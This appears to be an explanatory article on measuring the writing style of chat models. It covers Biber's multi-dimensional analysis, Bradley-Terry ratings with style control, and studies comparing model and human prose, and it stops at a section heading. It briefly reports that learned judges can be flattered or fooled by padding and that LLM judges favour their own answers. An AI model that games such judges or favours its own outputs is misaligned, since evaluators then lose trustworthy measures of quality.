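# Measuring the writing style of chat models and separating it from substance in evaluations

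## What style, register and substance mean when chat models are compared

Chat models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are language models trained to answer people in conversation. Developers and researchers rank these models largely by preference. A person or a program reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Both the content of the answers and the way they are written affect the choice.

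Suppose someone asks how long hard-boiled eggs keep. One model replies in plain prose:

> They keep for about a week in the fridge, peeled or not, if they go in within two hours of cooking. They don't freeze well because the whites turn rubbery.

Another model puts the same facts under a heading:

> **Storing hard-boiled eggs**
>
> - **Fridge:** about a week, peeled or not
> - **After cooking:** put them away within two hours
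> - **Freezer:** don't, because the whites turn rubbery

If 75 out of 100 voters choose the list, they prefer lists, or perhaps they found the line they needed faster. We can't tell from their votes which model knows more about eggs. In real comparisons, two models seldom give exactly the same facts, so their answers usually differ in both content and writing. Each vote combines the voter's judgment of both into a single preference.

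The question voters are asked also affects what their votes measure. The public voting site Arena, in *How It Works*, tells users to pick the answer that "best fits your needs", so users decide whether they need a fact or just something to glance at. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) reports an experiment in which 100 annotators compared AI answers with real answers from an online platform. For each pair, they chose which answer looked more like a person's writing and which they would rather like or endorse. They judged the AI answers less human-like in 93.3% of comparisons but still preferred them in 60.4%. Both questions appeared on the same screen, so answering one may have influenced the other, but the annotators still judged the same texts differently depending on the question.

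### How a chat model gets its way of writing

Every chat model starts as a base model. Developers create it by training a network on enormous amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), a stage the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls pre-training. A base model continues text and is not trained to answer questions. For example, if asked for the capital of France, it may respond with more quiz questions, about Germany and then Italy, because quiz questions in its training data tend to come in runs (Verma, 2026, *What Broke & Why*).

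Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining and turns the base model into a chat model. Researchers also call the result an instruct model. *Position* (2025), a paper on testing the reasoning of base models, uses that name for any model with some post-training. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that the model still learns to predict the next token at this stage, but the text is now instructions paired with good responses. By learning to reproduce those responses, the model picks up their format and phrasing along with their content.

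The next stage is preference tuning, in which people compare pairs of answers and developers train the model towards the kind they chose. Developers often use a learned judge, a second network trained to predict people's choices. Verma says this stage teaches better organisation and less rambling, among other things, but warns that a learned judge can be "flattered, padded, and fooled". Many developers then add reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the outcome, such as whether a mathematical answer matches the known one. These checks place fairly few constraints on wording.

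The demonstrations and preferences used in training shape much of a model's prose, and the same kind of preferences later determine how the finished model ranks. If the people who compare answers during training like headings, the model will learn to write them, which may then win it votes.

### Register, genre and style

In linguistics, Biber and Conrad's *Register, Genre, and Style* treats the three terms in its title as three ways of looking at a text. A register is a variety of language associated with a particular situation of use. Conversation is full of "I", "you" and questions because two people are present and interacting. A news report has few of these because its writer addresses nobody in particular and her own feelings aren't relevant. The difference is one of degree, since both registers use nouns and pronouns, but conversation has more pronouns and news has more nouns. Genre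 concerns the conventions that structure a complete text, some of which occur only once in it, like the opening of a letter. For Biber and Conrad, style, like register, concerns features that recur through a text, but these features serve no communicative function and reflect the aesthetic preferences of an author or a period.

The distinction between register and style is hard to apply to a chat model. The bullets in the egg answer are a feature of register because they help someone standing at an open fridge. If a model also puts bullets in a letter of condolence, they look more like a habit of style. The bullets are identical in both cases, so we can't tell why the model used them by counting them.

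A comparison of chat models therefore needs a definition of style that does not depend on motive. Style here means every property of an answer that can change while its claims, reasoning and advice stay the same. Substance means the claims, reasoning and advice themselves, including whether they are correct and complete. This definition of style is broader than Biber and Conrad's because it includes features that are useful. It also means that preferring an answer for its style is not necessarily a mistake. As Arena wrote in a July 2026 post on factual accuracy, "Rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do."

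Register still matters for measurement. Berber Sardinha (2025) points out in *Corpus Linguistics and Artificial Intelligence* that the features of a register occur in groups. Academic prose combines long noun phrases with passives and nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives), while conversation combines contractions with personal pronouns. Biber's multi-dimensional analysis is a statistical method for finding such groups. Berber Sardinha also argues that comparisons of AI and human text should hold the register constant. Otherwise, comparing a chat answer with a novel, for example, mostly measures the difference between answering a question and telling a story. Giving two chat models the same prompt removes much of this problem, though one may still answer conversationally and the other formally.

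### Hedging and length

Some hedges are part of an answer's substance. "This rash is probably ringworm" and "this rash is ringworm" make different claims. If the chance of ringworm is 70%, the first is about right and the second overstates the case, and a patient might sensibly act differently on each. Other hedges are padding that can be cut without changing the claim, as when "it is worth bearing in mind that eggs keep for a week" becomes "eggs keep for a week".

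Arena's scoring of factual accuracy also covers answers that make no checkable claims. When only one of two answers makes such claims, the pair counts as a tie if the claims are mostly true, and as a loss for that answer if they are false. An answer can therefore lose by asserting something false but not by asserting nothing, so the decision to assert something counts as substance. The rule doesn't specify how to score a claim hedged with "probably", which falls between asserting something and saying nothing.

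Length is even harder to classify as style or substance. The egg answer could be longer because it adds a cheerful greeting, which is style, or a warning to throw away eggs that sat out overnight, which is substance. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang imagine an accurate but terse model and another that is less often correct but writes long, flowery, well-formatted answers, where the length is mostly decoration. They also acknowledge that length and quality can have a common cause, such as a worked explanation for a reasoning problem, which makes an answer both longer and better. Arena notes that a long answer full of facts may also win a vote by seeming comprehensive while introducing errors.

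Correlations alone cannot separate style from substance. *RSI Arena* (2026) rated ten models using 795 human votes and found that models with longer median answers got higher ratings. The correlation was 0.78, or 0.72 after adjusting for measured style. With only ten models, a correlation must exceed about 0.65 to be distinguishable from chance. Both figures do, but the difference between them means little. The longer answers may have contained more of what people wanted, or the adjustment may have missed part of length's effect on readers.

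The definition of style classifies edits more reliably than it classifies features such as length. Cutting a greeting and cutting a warning both shorten a response, but only cutting the warning changes its substance. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) uses this distinction to test language models that score research ideas. The researchers change an idea's presentation while keeping its scientific content fixed, and record how far the score moves. Separately, they change the scientific quality and check whether the score changes. They also compare a strong idea in plain words with a weak one in persuasive language. A good evaluator has to do well on all of these, since a model that gave every idea the same score would be unaffected by style but unable to tell strong ideas from weak ones.

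### Voters, judges and reward models

An Arena voter types any prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the official ranking. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reported about 240,000 votes from about 90,000 users between April 2023 and January 2024, and by June 2026 Arena had collected more than 82 million votes.

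Human evaluation is slow, so researchers often use a language model as a judge instead, prompting it to score answers or choose between them. Judges' preferences differ from people's. In September 2026 Arena reported that judges choose their own responses 70% more often than humans do.

A reward model is narrower, taking an answer and returning a number. According to *From Tokens To Agents*, it learns patterns in human judgement from thousands of ranked comparisons without having to write anything itself. Developers use reward models in post-training as well as in evaluation, so any stylistic preference a reward model has learned can pass into the next chat model. Sometimes that preference matches the user's. *EVALUESTEER* (2025) tests whether reward models can follow a particular user's preferences, using profiles that combine the user's values and preferred style, and answer pairs that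 cross the two. An evaluator that ignored style would get some verdicts wrong for a user who has asked for short, plain answers.

These evaluators either score each answer separately, which is absolute scoring, or pick the better of two, which is pairwise choice. Chiang and colleagues chose pairwise comparison for Arena because they saw no easy way to get a large and varied crowd to apply one marking scheme consistently. Most people can say which of two answers they prefer, even if they would give the same answer different scores. Pairwise choice also removes the effect of a judge's overall generosity, since adding a point to every answer changes all the absolute scores but none of the choices. However, the winner may still be a poor answer, because a voter can pick the better of two bad answers instead of pressing the "both are bad" button.

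### From votes to ratings

To turn millions of separate choices into a ranking, Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each chat model a single strength. If models A and B have strengths *a* and *b*, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*))

Equal strengths give a probability of one half. Only the difference between strengths matters, so the analyst can fix one of them at zero.

If model A beats model B in 75 of 100 votes, its odds of winning are three to one. With B's strength set to zero, A's strength is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10. A third model, C, beats B in 60 of 100 votes, so its strength is about 0.41. A therefore leads C by 0.69, and the formula predicts that A would win about 67 of 100 votes against C, although the two have never been compared directly. With many models, no set of strengths will fit every pair's results exactly, so a logistic regression finds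 the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Arena then rescales the strengths to the range of chess ratings, which doesn't change the predictions. On the chess scale itself, where 400 points correspond to odds of ten to one, A's lead over B would be about 191 points.

Now suppose A is the model that answered the question about eggs with a list, B is the one that answered in prose, and they also give the same content as each other on every other question, each in its own style. A still leads by 1.10, because a single score per model combines everything that affects votes. Style control adds differences in measured style to the regression in an attempt to attribute such a lead to the headings and bullets that produced it.

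Whether to trust such a correction depends on three questions. Can researchers reduce the many countable features of an answer to a few dimensions that are meaningful to readers? Do those dimensions explain the choices of voters, judges and reward models, or do these evaluators mostly respond to substance correlated with style? Does correcting for style make an evaluation more accurate, or does it only change the results?

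Preferences may be a poor guide to accuracy. *Style Outweighs Substance*, a study of judges in alignment benchmarking, found that their preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures. Arena checked more than two million claims from real conversations and found only a weak positive relation between a model's standing with voters and its factual accuracy. Neither result proves that style explains the mismatch. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) defines factuality as the truth of claims according to credible sources on the internet. This is only one part of substance, and a model can be factual while refusing to give an informative answer. Still, a style-corrected ranking would have to match a standard of this sort, independent of the votes, better than the uncorrected ranking does.

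## How to extract style dimensions from a collection of texts

The linguist Douglas Biber developed multi-dimensional analysis (MDA) to describe how spoken and written English differ. In *Variation across Speech and Writing* (1988), he counted 67 grammatical and lexical features in texts from 23 registers. He found groups of features that tended to occur together, called dimensions, and scored every text on each one. Researchers now score chat models' output on his six main dimensions, or repeat the procedure on new texts to find other dimensions.

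### Choosing the texts

MDA groups features by how they correlate, so it can only use features that vary across the collection. If the collection contained only phone calls, every text would be full of "I" and "you", and the contrast between chatting and informing would hardly show. A collection for MDA should therefore be large and cover different situations of use. *Introduction to the mda.biber R package* recommends about five times as many texts as features, or about 335 texts for 67 features.

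In MDA, each text counts as one observation. Biber (2012) contrasts this text-linguistic approach with a variationist one, which treats each occurrence of a word or construction as a separate case. A variationist might collect every place where a writer could have used either "don't" or "do not" and ask what predicts the choice. A researcher using MDA would instead count the contractions in each text and check which other features are frequent in it. This suits the study of votes, because a voter also judges a whole answer.

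A text's score on a style dimension can depend on which part of it the researcher samples. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, split human texts in two and found that the second parts scored an average of 1.5 points lower on Biber's first dimension. Comparing the openings of one model's answers with the endings of another's would include some of this difference. Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, avoided the problem by cutting human and generated texts to the same length, 400 tokens plus the rest of the sentence.

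### Counting the features

A program called a tagger labels each word with its part of speech. Rules and word lists then pick out the features. Biber's 67 features fall into 16 groups, listed here with examples adapted from *Aggregate Counts of Linguistic Features* (Brown and Reinhart, 2024).

| Group | Features |
|---|---|
| Tense and aspect (3) | past tense; present tense; perfect aspect ("have written") |
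| Adverbials (2) | place ("outdoors"); time ("soon") |
| Pronouns and pro-verbs (7) | first person; second person; third person; "it"; demonstrative; indefinite ("someone"); "do" standing in for a verb |
| Questions (1) | direct wh- questions |
| Nominal forms (3) | nominalisations ("adjustment"); gerunds; other nouns |
| Passives (2) | without an agent; with "by" |
| Stative forms (2) | "be" as main verb; existential "there" |
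| Subordination (18) | "that" clauses after verbs and after adjectives; wh- clauses; infinitives; present and past participial clauses; reduced relatives of both kinds; "that" relatives and wh- relatives, each on subject and object; pied piping ("in which"); relatives that comment on a whole sentence; "because"; "though"; "if"; other subordinators |
| Modification (4) | prepositional phrases; attributive adjectives ("the big horse"); predicative adjectives ("the horse is big"); adverbs |
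| Vocabulary (2) | type-token ratio (different words divided by all words); mean word length |
| Word classes (7) | conjuncts ("however"); downtoners ("barely"); hedges ("almost"); amplifiers ("extremely"); emphatics ("really"); discourse particles ("well"); demonstratives ("this") |
| Modals (3) | possibility ("may"); necessity ("must"); prediction ("will") |
| Verb classes (4) | public ("declare"); private ("believe"); suasive ("insist"); "seem" and "appear" |
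| Reduced and dispreferred forms (5) | contractions; dropped "that"; stranded prepositions; split infinitives; split auxiliaries |
| Coordination (2) | of phrases; of clauses |
| Negation (2) | "no answer is good"; "that isn't good" |

Three free tools automate most of this process. The Multidimensional Analysis Tagger (MAT), which Nini built on the Stanford Tagger, counts the features and plots a text on the 1988 dimensions. Brown and Reinhart's pseudobibeR counts them in R, using either of two general-purpose parsers. Its Python counterpart, pybiber, can also run the factor analysis. *Neurobiber* (2025), which presents a faster extractor of Biber-style features, names two more open tools, biberpy and profiling-ud.

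The tools count features differently. Le Foll and Shakir, in *The Multi-Feature Tagger of English (MFTE)*, give the example of "on the other hand". MAT, like Biber's 1988 program, counts the phrase as one conjunct and ignores the words inside it. Their own tagger counts the conjunct and also the preposition, determiner, adjective and noun in it. Researchers should therefore use the same tool on every text they compare.

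Longer texts contain more of everything, so the tools convert counts to rates, usually per 1,000 words. (Type-token ratio and word length stay on their own scales.) Rates still differ enormously in size. A text may have 180 nouns per 1,000 words and six possibility modals, and in a plain sum the nouns would drown out the modals. Standardising solves this:

z = (rate in this text − mean rate) / standard deviation of the rate

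A z-score of 2 means that the text's rate is two standard deviations above average, whether the feature is common or rare.

### Finding the factors and naming them

Factor analysis treats each standardised feature as a mixture of a few unobserved factors:

z = *l*₁F₁ + *l*₂F₂ + … + *e*

Each F is a factor, each *l* is the feature's loading on that factor, and *e* is the part the factors don't explain. If contractions, "I" and private verbs all load heavily on F₁, texts with many of one tend to have many of the others. A feature with a negative loading becomes less common as the factor rises. Features that barely correlate with any other can't help define a factor, so the mda.biber program drops those whose correlations are all below 0.20.

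Many different sets of factors can explain the data equally well. A rotation selects one set by turning the axes until each feature loads strongly on as few factors as possible. MDA conventionally uses Promax, an oblique rotation, which allows the factors to correlate. An orthogonal rotation would force them to be uncorrelated, and there is no good reason to expect, say, storytelling and chattiness to be unrelated.

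The researcher has to decide how many factors to keep. Each factor has an eigenvalue, the amount of variance it accounts for, where 1 is the variance of a single feature. One rule is to keep every factor with an eigenvalue above 1. Another is to plot the eigenvalues in descending order and stop where the curve flattens. The two rules can give very different numbers of factors. In pybiber's sample data, 170 student papers from 17 disciplines, the tenth eigenvalue is still about 1.8, so the first rule would keep at least ten factors, while the tool's demonstration keeps three.

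Finally, the researcher interprets each factor as a dimension of style by looking for what the features with large loadings, conventionally above 0.35 or below −0.35, have in common. Contractions, "I", "you" and verbs like "think" suit people who are talking to each other without time to plan, whereas nouns, prepositions and long words pack in information, so Biber called this dimension "involved versus informational production".

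### The six dimensions of 1988

The table gives the features that matter most at each end of Biber's dimensions, from the loadings that Nieth and colleagues reproduce.

| Dimension | High scores | Low scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Involved v. informational | private verbs, contractions, present tense, "I" and "you", dropped "that" | nouns, long words, prepositions, varied vocabulary, attributive adjectives |
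| 2. Narrative v. non-narrative | past tense, third-person pronouns, perfect aspect, public verbs | few of these |
| 3. Explicit v. situation-dependent reference | wh- relative clauses, coordinated phrases, nominalisations | time and place adverbials, other adverbs |
| 4. Overt persuasion v. neutral exposition | infinitives, "will" and "would", suasive verbs, "if" clauses, "must" and "should" | few of these |
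| 5. Abstract v. non-abstract information | conjuncts, passives, past participial clauses | few of these |
| 6. On-line elaboration v. integrated information | "that" clauses after verbs and adjectives, demonstratives | few of these |

"On-line" in the sixth dimension means composed in real time, as in an unscripted lecture. The third dimension separates texts with explicit references from texts with references that depend on a shared time and place, such as "here" and "now".

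Only dimensions 1 and 3 have features with large negative loadings. A low score on any other dimension means only that a text lacks certain features. A recipe and a legal contract could both score low on narrative and have little else in common. Scores on dimension 1 also spread out more than scores on dimension 6, because they sum 28 features instead of four, so a gap of three points may be small on dimension 1 and large on dimension 6.

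The sign of each dimension also needs checking. Milička and colleagues label the positive end of dimension 3 "situation-dependent", but the features that load positively on it are relative clauses and nominalisations, which instead mark explicit reference.

### A worked example

Suppose someone asks what to do about a drooping basil plant. Answer A has 25 words, counting each contraction as one:

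> I'd move it into a slightly bigger pot now. If it's wilting, it might just be short of water, so I'd check the soil first.

Answer B gives the same advice, also in 25 words:

> It's a good idea to move the plant to a slightly larger container at this stage. Wilting may mean it needs water, so it's best to check the soil first.

The table scores them on five of the 28 features of dimension 1. The reference means and standard deviations are invented, and the loadings are Biber's. Rates are per 1,000 words, so each occurrence in a 25-word answer adds 40. "Inspection" and "wilting" don't count among B's nouns because nominalisations and gerunds are separate features.

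| Feature | Mean (SD), invented | A: count, rate | A: z | B: count, rate | B: z | Loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractions | 20 (20) | 3, 120 | 5.0 | 0, 0 | −1.0 | 0.90 |
| First-person pronouns | 30 (25) | 2, 80 | 2.0 | 0, 0 | −1.2 | 0.74 |
| Possibility modals | 10 (10) | 1, 40 | 3.0 | 1, 40 | 3.0 | 0.50 |
| Nouns | 180 (40) | 3, 120 | −1.5 | 6, 240 | 1.5 | −0.80 |
| Prepositions | 110 (25) | 2, 80 | −1.2 | 4, 160 | 2.0 | −0.54 |

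The usual dimension score adds the z-scores of features with large positive loadings and subtracts those with large negative ones:

A = 5.0 + 2.0 + 3.0 − (−1.5) − (−1.2) = 12.7

B = −1.0 − 1.2 + 3.0 − 1.5 − 2.0 = −2.7

A is far more involved than B, which matches how the two texts read. This sum is unit-weighted, meaning that every feature that passes the cut-off counts equally. Nieth and colleagues instead describe a score that multiplies each z-score by its loading before adding. With that method, A scores 9.3 and B scores −2.6. The order is the same, but contractions now make up 48% of A's score instead of 39%, and the possibility modal contributes less.

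Weighting each feature by its loading avoids an abrupt change at the cut-off, where unit weights count a feature with a loading of 0.36 fully and ignore one with a loading of 0.34. Unit weights depend less on the exact loadings, which come from one collection and would shift somewhat in another. Either method is defensible, but they use different scales, so scores from one can't be compared directly with scores from the other.

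A dimension score can partly reflect substance. Rewording B to say that wilting "indicates" a lack of water would remove its possibility modal and lower its score, but would also make its claim stronger.

### Old dimensions or new ones

A researcher can project a new collection onto the 1988 dimensions or run a separate factor analysis on it. *Textbook English* (Le Foll, 2024) calls the first approach additive MDA and the second full MDA.

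Projecting new texts onto Biber's 1988 dimensions makes chat answers comparable with human registers such as conversation, fiction and news, but only if the researcher standardises with Biber's means and standard deviations. If the researcher used the new collection's means and standard deviations instead, a score of zero would mean "average for these answers", and the comparison with human registers would be lost. Projection also needs far fewer texts than a new factor analysis, because it estimates no loadings. However, Biber's texts were mostly British English from the 1960s and 1970s, and his dimensions will miss any way in which the new texts differ from each other but his did not.

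Dimensions extracted from a new collection describe its texts more faithfully than existing dimensions do, but they make scores harder to compare across collections. Milička and colleagues, for example, studied texts in English and Czech. They projected the English texts onto Biber's six dimensions with MAT. For the Czech texts, they used a model with 137 features and eight dimensions that Cvrček and others had fitted to a Czech corpus in 2018. One of those eight dimensions, "polythematic versus monothematic", has no counterpart among Biber's six. Czech and English scores cannot be compared directly, even on dimensions with similar labels.

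Some researchers do both kinds of analysis. In *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human*, Dentella, Huang and colleagues (2025) first ran a principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, on the rates of 27 function words ("the", "of", "not" and so on) in their corpus of essays and encyclopedia entries. They then used MAT to interpret the differences. The fitted components can pick up contrasts specific to the new texts, and the 1988 dimensions help to interpret those contrasts. This seems the best approach for evaluations of chat models if the researcher has enough answers to fit components.

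### Short answers

In the basil example, a single use of "may" put answer B three standard deviations above the mean. If answer A had said "if it wilts" instead of "if it's wilting", its score would have fallen from 12.7 to 10.7. In a 500-word answer, losing one contraction would lower the score by only 0.1.

In short texts, estimated rates are least reliable for rare features. A feature that occurs ten times per 1,000 words should appear about four times in 400 words. If occurrences were independent, the count would typically be off by about two, so the estimated rate would be ten per 1,000, give or take five. The estimate for nouns is proportionally more precise. At 180 nouns per 1,000 words, the expected count in 400 words is 72, give or take eight. Nieth and colleagues take 400 tokens as the minimum for stable features. That is a reasonable working limit, but some of the 67 features will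 still be unreliable in a single text of that length.

Type-token ratio falls as a text gets longer, because writers repeat more words as they go on. By default, pseudobibeR corrects for this with a moving average, but it switches to the uncorrected ratio if the smallest document in the collection has fewer than 200 tokens. One short answer can therefore change how it measures vocabulary in all the other documents.

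Researchers could discard answers under 400 tokens, but they need short answers to study whether voters favour length. They could also join many short answers by the same model into one long text. This would make the measured rates more stable and describe the model's style well, but researchers could no longer relate each answer's style to the vote on that answer.

Isobelle Clarke and Jack Grieve developed another solution for tweets. They record only whether each feature occurs in a tweet, and replace factor analysis with multiple correspondence analysis, which does a similar job for yes-or-no data. Answer A would count as having contractions whether it had three or two, so the small edit to "it's" would no longer matter. But longer texts have room for more features, and the first dimension they found mostly separated long tweets from short ones, so they looked for style in the later dimensions.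 The method also works less well on longer texts, because nearly every 400-word answer contains at least one noun, preposition and adjective. It would suit a set of replies that are all short better than a mix of single sentences and essays.

### Lists, code and tagger errors

Brown and Reinhart warn that irregular spelling and punctuation will probably make the counts unreliable unless someone tunes the tagger for them. Markdown and code, both common in chat answers, are full of irregular punctuation. A tagger may tag a variable name as a noun, or treat five bullet points as one sentence because none ends in a full stop. Cleaning the text can make this worse. Nieth and colleagues replaced line breaks with spaces, which is harmless in a news story but would turn a list into one long string.

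Some unusual counts are accurate. "Fridge: about a week" has no verb, so it should lower the verb rate. A sensible approach is to remove code blocks before tagging, keep the words of headings and bullets, mark where each item ends, and count the formatting separately.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a tagger works. Le Foll and Shakir note that taggers usually label slightly over 97% of tokens correctly, but get every word right in only about half of sentences. Easy words such as "the" inflate the first figure. Accuracy also depends on the kind of text. In the evaluations they review, one version of Biber's tagger scored well above 90% on nearly all the features checked in academic writing, while another study found much lower accuracy on several features in statutes, including agentless passives. A tagger tested on newspapers may therefore not work equally well on chat answers.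 Checking each feature by hand in a few dozen answers would show which counts to leave out.

### Criticisms of the method

Greg Watson published an MDA of the Australian writer Mudrooroo's prose in 1994, and Biber responded a year later with an article on the method's computational, statistical and interpretive techniques. Critics have found weaknesses in all three kinds of technique.

Most published studies include little information about how accurate their tagger was. Le Foll and Shakir cite a comparison of three taggers on only four features, in which the differences were large enough to change the conclusions. Biber has written that the tagging program "provides the foundation for MD studies" and that few people recognise its importance. His tagger is not publicly available and has changed considerably since 1988, so outsiders cannot rerun the later studies that used it. They can roughly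 rerun the original analysis, because Biber published his rules in 1988 and Nini rebuilt the program from them with only very minor differences.

One statistical objection is that a factor analysis describes only the collection it was fitted to, so a poor sample of English gives poor dimensions of English. Biber replied in *Methodological issues regarding corpus-based analyses of linguistic variation* (1990) that existing corpora were adequate for many analyses, though he welcomed larger and more representative ones. His reply supports the dimensions as a description of the registers he sampled, but it can't show that they cover kinds of text that didn't exist then. Another objection is that some replications, including one by David Lee in 2000, have failed to reproduce earlier results.

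When features are counted per 1,000 words, a text dense with nouns has less room for verbs, so the rates of all its verb features tend to fall together, whatever the writer's purpose. This trade-off may account for part of the contrast between involved and informational writing. Le Foll and Shakir's tagger can avoid it for some features by using other baselines, for example by reporting present-tense verbs as a percentage of finite verbs. Le Foll's revised version of MDA also adds reliability checks for each feature and special treatment for features with skewed distributions.

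Interpretation is the most subjective step. Two analysts can keep different numbers of factors or give different names to factors with identical loadings. Names can be tested, though. If a dimension measures involvement, conversation should score high on it and official documents low, and they do. Milička and colleagues add that follow-up studies have corroborated such dimensions and found that they match people's intuitions about genre. This evidence supports the broad contrasts more strongly than any exact label. These checks also can't detect features missing from the original list, since factor analysis only groups features that somebody decided to count. Biber's 67 features, for example, include no headings, bullets or bold type.

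## Where chat models fall on the dimensions of human writing

Most research on the style of chat models compares their texts with human texts written for the same purpose. Researchers count Biber's features in both, then compare the features one by one or combine them into dimension scores. To get matching texts, some researchers give a model the beginning of a human text and ask it to continue in the same style. Others describe a situation, such as two friends talking about holidays over dinner, and ask for a text that fits it.

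Continuing a text and writing from a description test different abilities. A model that continues a text can copy the sample's style. If the first 500 words contain 15 contractions, it only has to keep using them at that rate. A model that writes from a description must have learned roughly how often friends use contractions when they talk over dinner. Nieth and colleagues call the two set-ups explicit-register and implicit-register conditioning. Answering a user's question is more like writing from a description, since few users include a sample of the style they want.

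Many of the models in this research are now old. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3 came out between 2022 and 2024, and the newest models named in the studies below, such as Claude 4 Sonnet and Apertus, came out in 2025.

### Continuing a human text

*Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) compared model and human continuations of the same texts on 66 of Biber's features. The researchers took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each of 12,000 English texts, including academic papers, news, fiction and television scripts. They asked six models to continue the first passage for 500 words in the same style, tone and diction, and used the second passage as the human continuation. After they removed refusals and unusable answers, 8,290 texts had a continuation from every model.

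GPT-4o used present participial clauses 5.3 times as often as the human authors. One of its sentences has two: "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." It also used "that" clauses as subjects 2.6 times as often, nominalisations 2.1 times as often and coordinated phrases 1.9 times as often. Ratios can exaggerate the importance of rare features, but the gap in nominalisations was almost as large as the gap in participial clauses when measured relative to how much the differences varied from text to text (Cohen's d of 1.23 and 1.38, respectively).

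The other chat models in the study were GPT-4o Mini and the tuned versions of Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters. All four models used participial clauses at two to five times the human rate, and nominalisations at one and a half to two times the human rate. The larger model of each pair was no closer to human writing than the smaller one.

To test how distinctive these habits are, Reinhart and colleagues trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to identify whether a person or one of the six models wrote a text. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing among the seven options. When it was wrong, it had usually confused two sizes of the same model. It was much better at telling human from model writing, mislabeling only 4.2% of model texts as human and 9.8% of human texts as a model's.

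The habits did not fully carry over to another genre and model. The researchers trained classifiers to separate human text from one model's text, and accuracy dropped sharply when they applied them to scientific abstracts by GPT-3.5. Classifiers trained on text from chat models still did better than chance, but those trained on text from Llama's base models did not.

### Measuring the shift on each dimension

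Since people's style also changes in the course of a text, Milička and colleagues measured 16 models against that human variation. As in the study by Reinhart and colleagues, the models continued the first 500 words of human texts. For each dimension, the researchers calculated a normalised shift:

*b* = mean of (human second part − model's continuation) / standard error of (human second part − human first part)

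They then combined the shifts on all the dimensions into a single length:

*B* = √(*b*₁² + *b*₂² + … )

Suppose the human second parts average 2 on dimension 1, a model's continuations average −4, and the standard error is 0.3. The shift is then (2 − (−4)) / 0.3 = 20, where a positive shift means that the model scored lower. If the model also has a shift of 15 on dimension 3 and none on the other four, *B* is 25.

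These numbers are useful for ranking models that continued the same texts, but they are not effect sizes in the usual sense, because a standard error shrinks as the number of texts grows. If the standard error of 0.3 came from 400 texts, the standard deviation of the human differences was 6, so the model had moved by one standard deviation, or 20 standard errors. With 1,600 texts, the standard error would halve and the shift would be 40 standard errors, even though the model's writing had not changed.

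In English, most models moved from involved towards informational writing on dimension 1 and away from abstract information on dimension 5. They moved furthest on dimension 3, where the researchers report that every model shifted towards explicit reference. Their label for this dimension is the wrong way round, so their result alone can't establish the direction of the shift, but other studies give it some support. Reinhart and colleagues found that the chat models they studied overused nominalisations and coordinated phrases, which raise the score for explicit reference. Dentella and colleagues found that ChatGPT's texts contained few adverbs, and adverbs lower the score.

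The average shift on dimension 2, narrative writing, was small, and Milička and colleagues conclude that this property is relatively easy for models to imitate. However, a model can match the human score without matching the human style, because opposite changes can cancel out within a dimension. Past-tense verbs and present participial clauses both raise the narrative score, and chat models tend to use fewer past-tense verbs and more participial clauses than people do. In a unit-weighted score, a drop of one standard deviation in past-tense verbs would cancel a rise of one standard deviation in participial clauses.

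The shifts were larger in Czech. The best result, from Claude 3 Opus, was a length of nearly 40, which even the worst models in English barely exceeded. Most models became more cohesive, general and factual than the human authors, and addressed the reader less. The researchers attribute the difference to the small share of Czech in training data. That is plausible, and several models could not produce usable Czech at all. However, the lengths in the two languages are not on the same scale, because each language has its own dimensions and standard errors. Readers can inspect the results text by text on the Czech National Corpus' interactive website, *Interpretable benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*.

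### What changes between a base model and a chat model

Both continuation studies found that base models write more like people than tuned models do. In the study by Reinhart and colleagues, Llama 3's base models used most features at close to human rates, and the tuned versions moved away from them. Because the base and tuned versions share their pre-training, this difference is good evidence that post-training causes much of the shift. Vocabulary followed the same pattern. GPT-4o used "tapestry" 155 times as often as people did, and the word appeared in 23% of its texts. The tuned Llama models also overused words such as "palpable" and "camaraderie". The base models' oddest words were mostly accidents. For example, the smaller base model used "Deborah" 52 times as often as people did, largely because a single text repeated the name 308 times.

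The base models' texts were still distinguishable from human ones. A classifier that added up the separate contributions of the features was right about 75% of the time, well below its accuracy on the chat models. A random forest did better because it could also use combinations of features. Base models seem to use each feature at roughly the human rate but to combine features less like people do.

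Among the 16 models that Milička and colleagues tested, the base version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters did best in English, with an average shift about as large as the difference between the two parts of a human text. An older base model, OpenAI's davinci-002, also did well, especially on dimension 3. It is a useful check because it came too early to learn from text written by chat models, as more recent base models may have done.

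The tuned version of Llama 3.1 failed completely on some texts, producing continuations that scored around −30 on dimension 1, far towards the informational end, regardless of the original's style. The effect was subtler in GPT-3.5. Compared with a version that simply completes text, its chat version changed fiction most and left news and academic writing roughly the same. This would make sense if post-training shifts all text towards informational prose, because news and academic writing are already informational and would change less.

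Part of the gap between base and tuned models may come from the prompts. In the Czech study, base models continued the human text, whereas tuned models summarised it or answered its questions, so the researchers had to tell them to continue it in the same style for at least 5,000 words. Asking for that much text could itself affect the writing. But the prompts alone are unlikely to explain why so many tuned models moved in the same direction.

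The part of post-training responsible is harder to identify. Reinhart and colleagues suggest that the raters' preferences or the choice of training tasks could explain differences between GPT-4o and Llama, but the companies do not publish enough detail to check. Nieth and colleagues suspect that the amount of tuning is responsible. In four of five registers, Apertus, an open model tuned on about 4 million examples, was closer to human writing than Llama 3.3, which was tuned on over 10 million. This is weak evidence because the two models also differ in their training data, architecture and method of preference tuning.

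### Writing from a description

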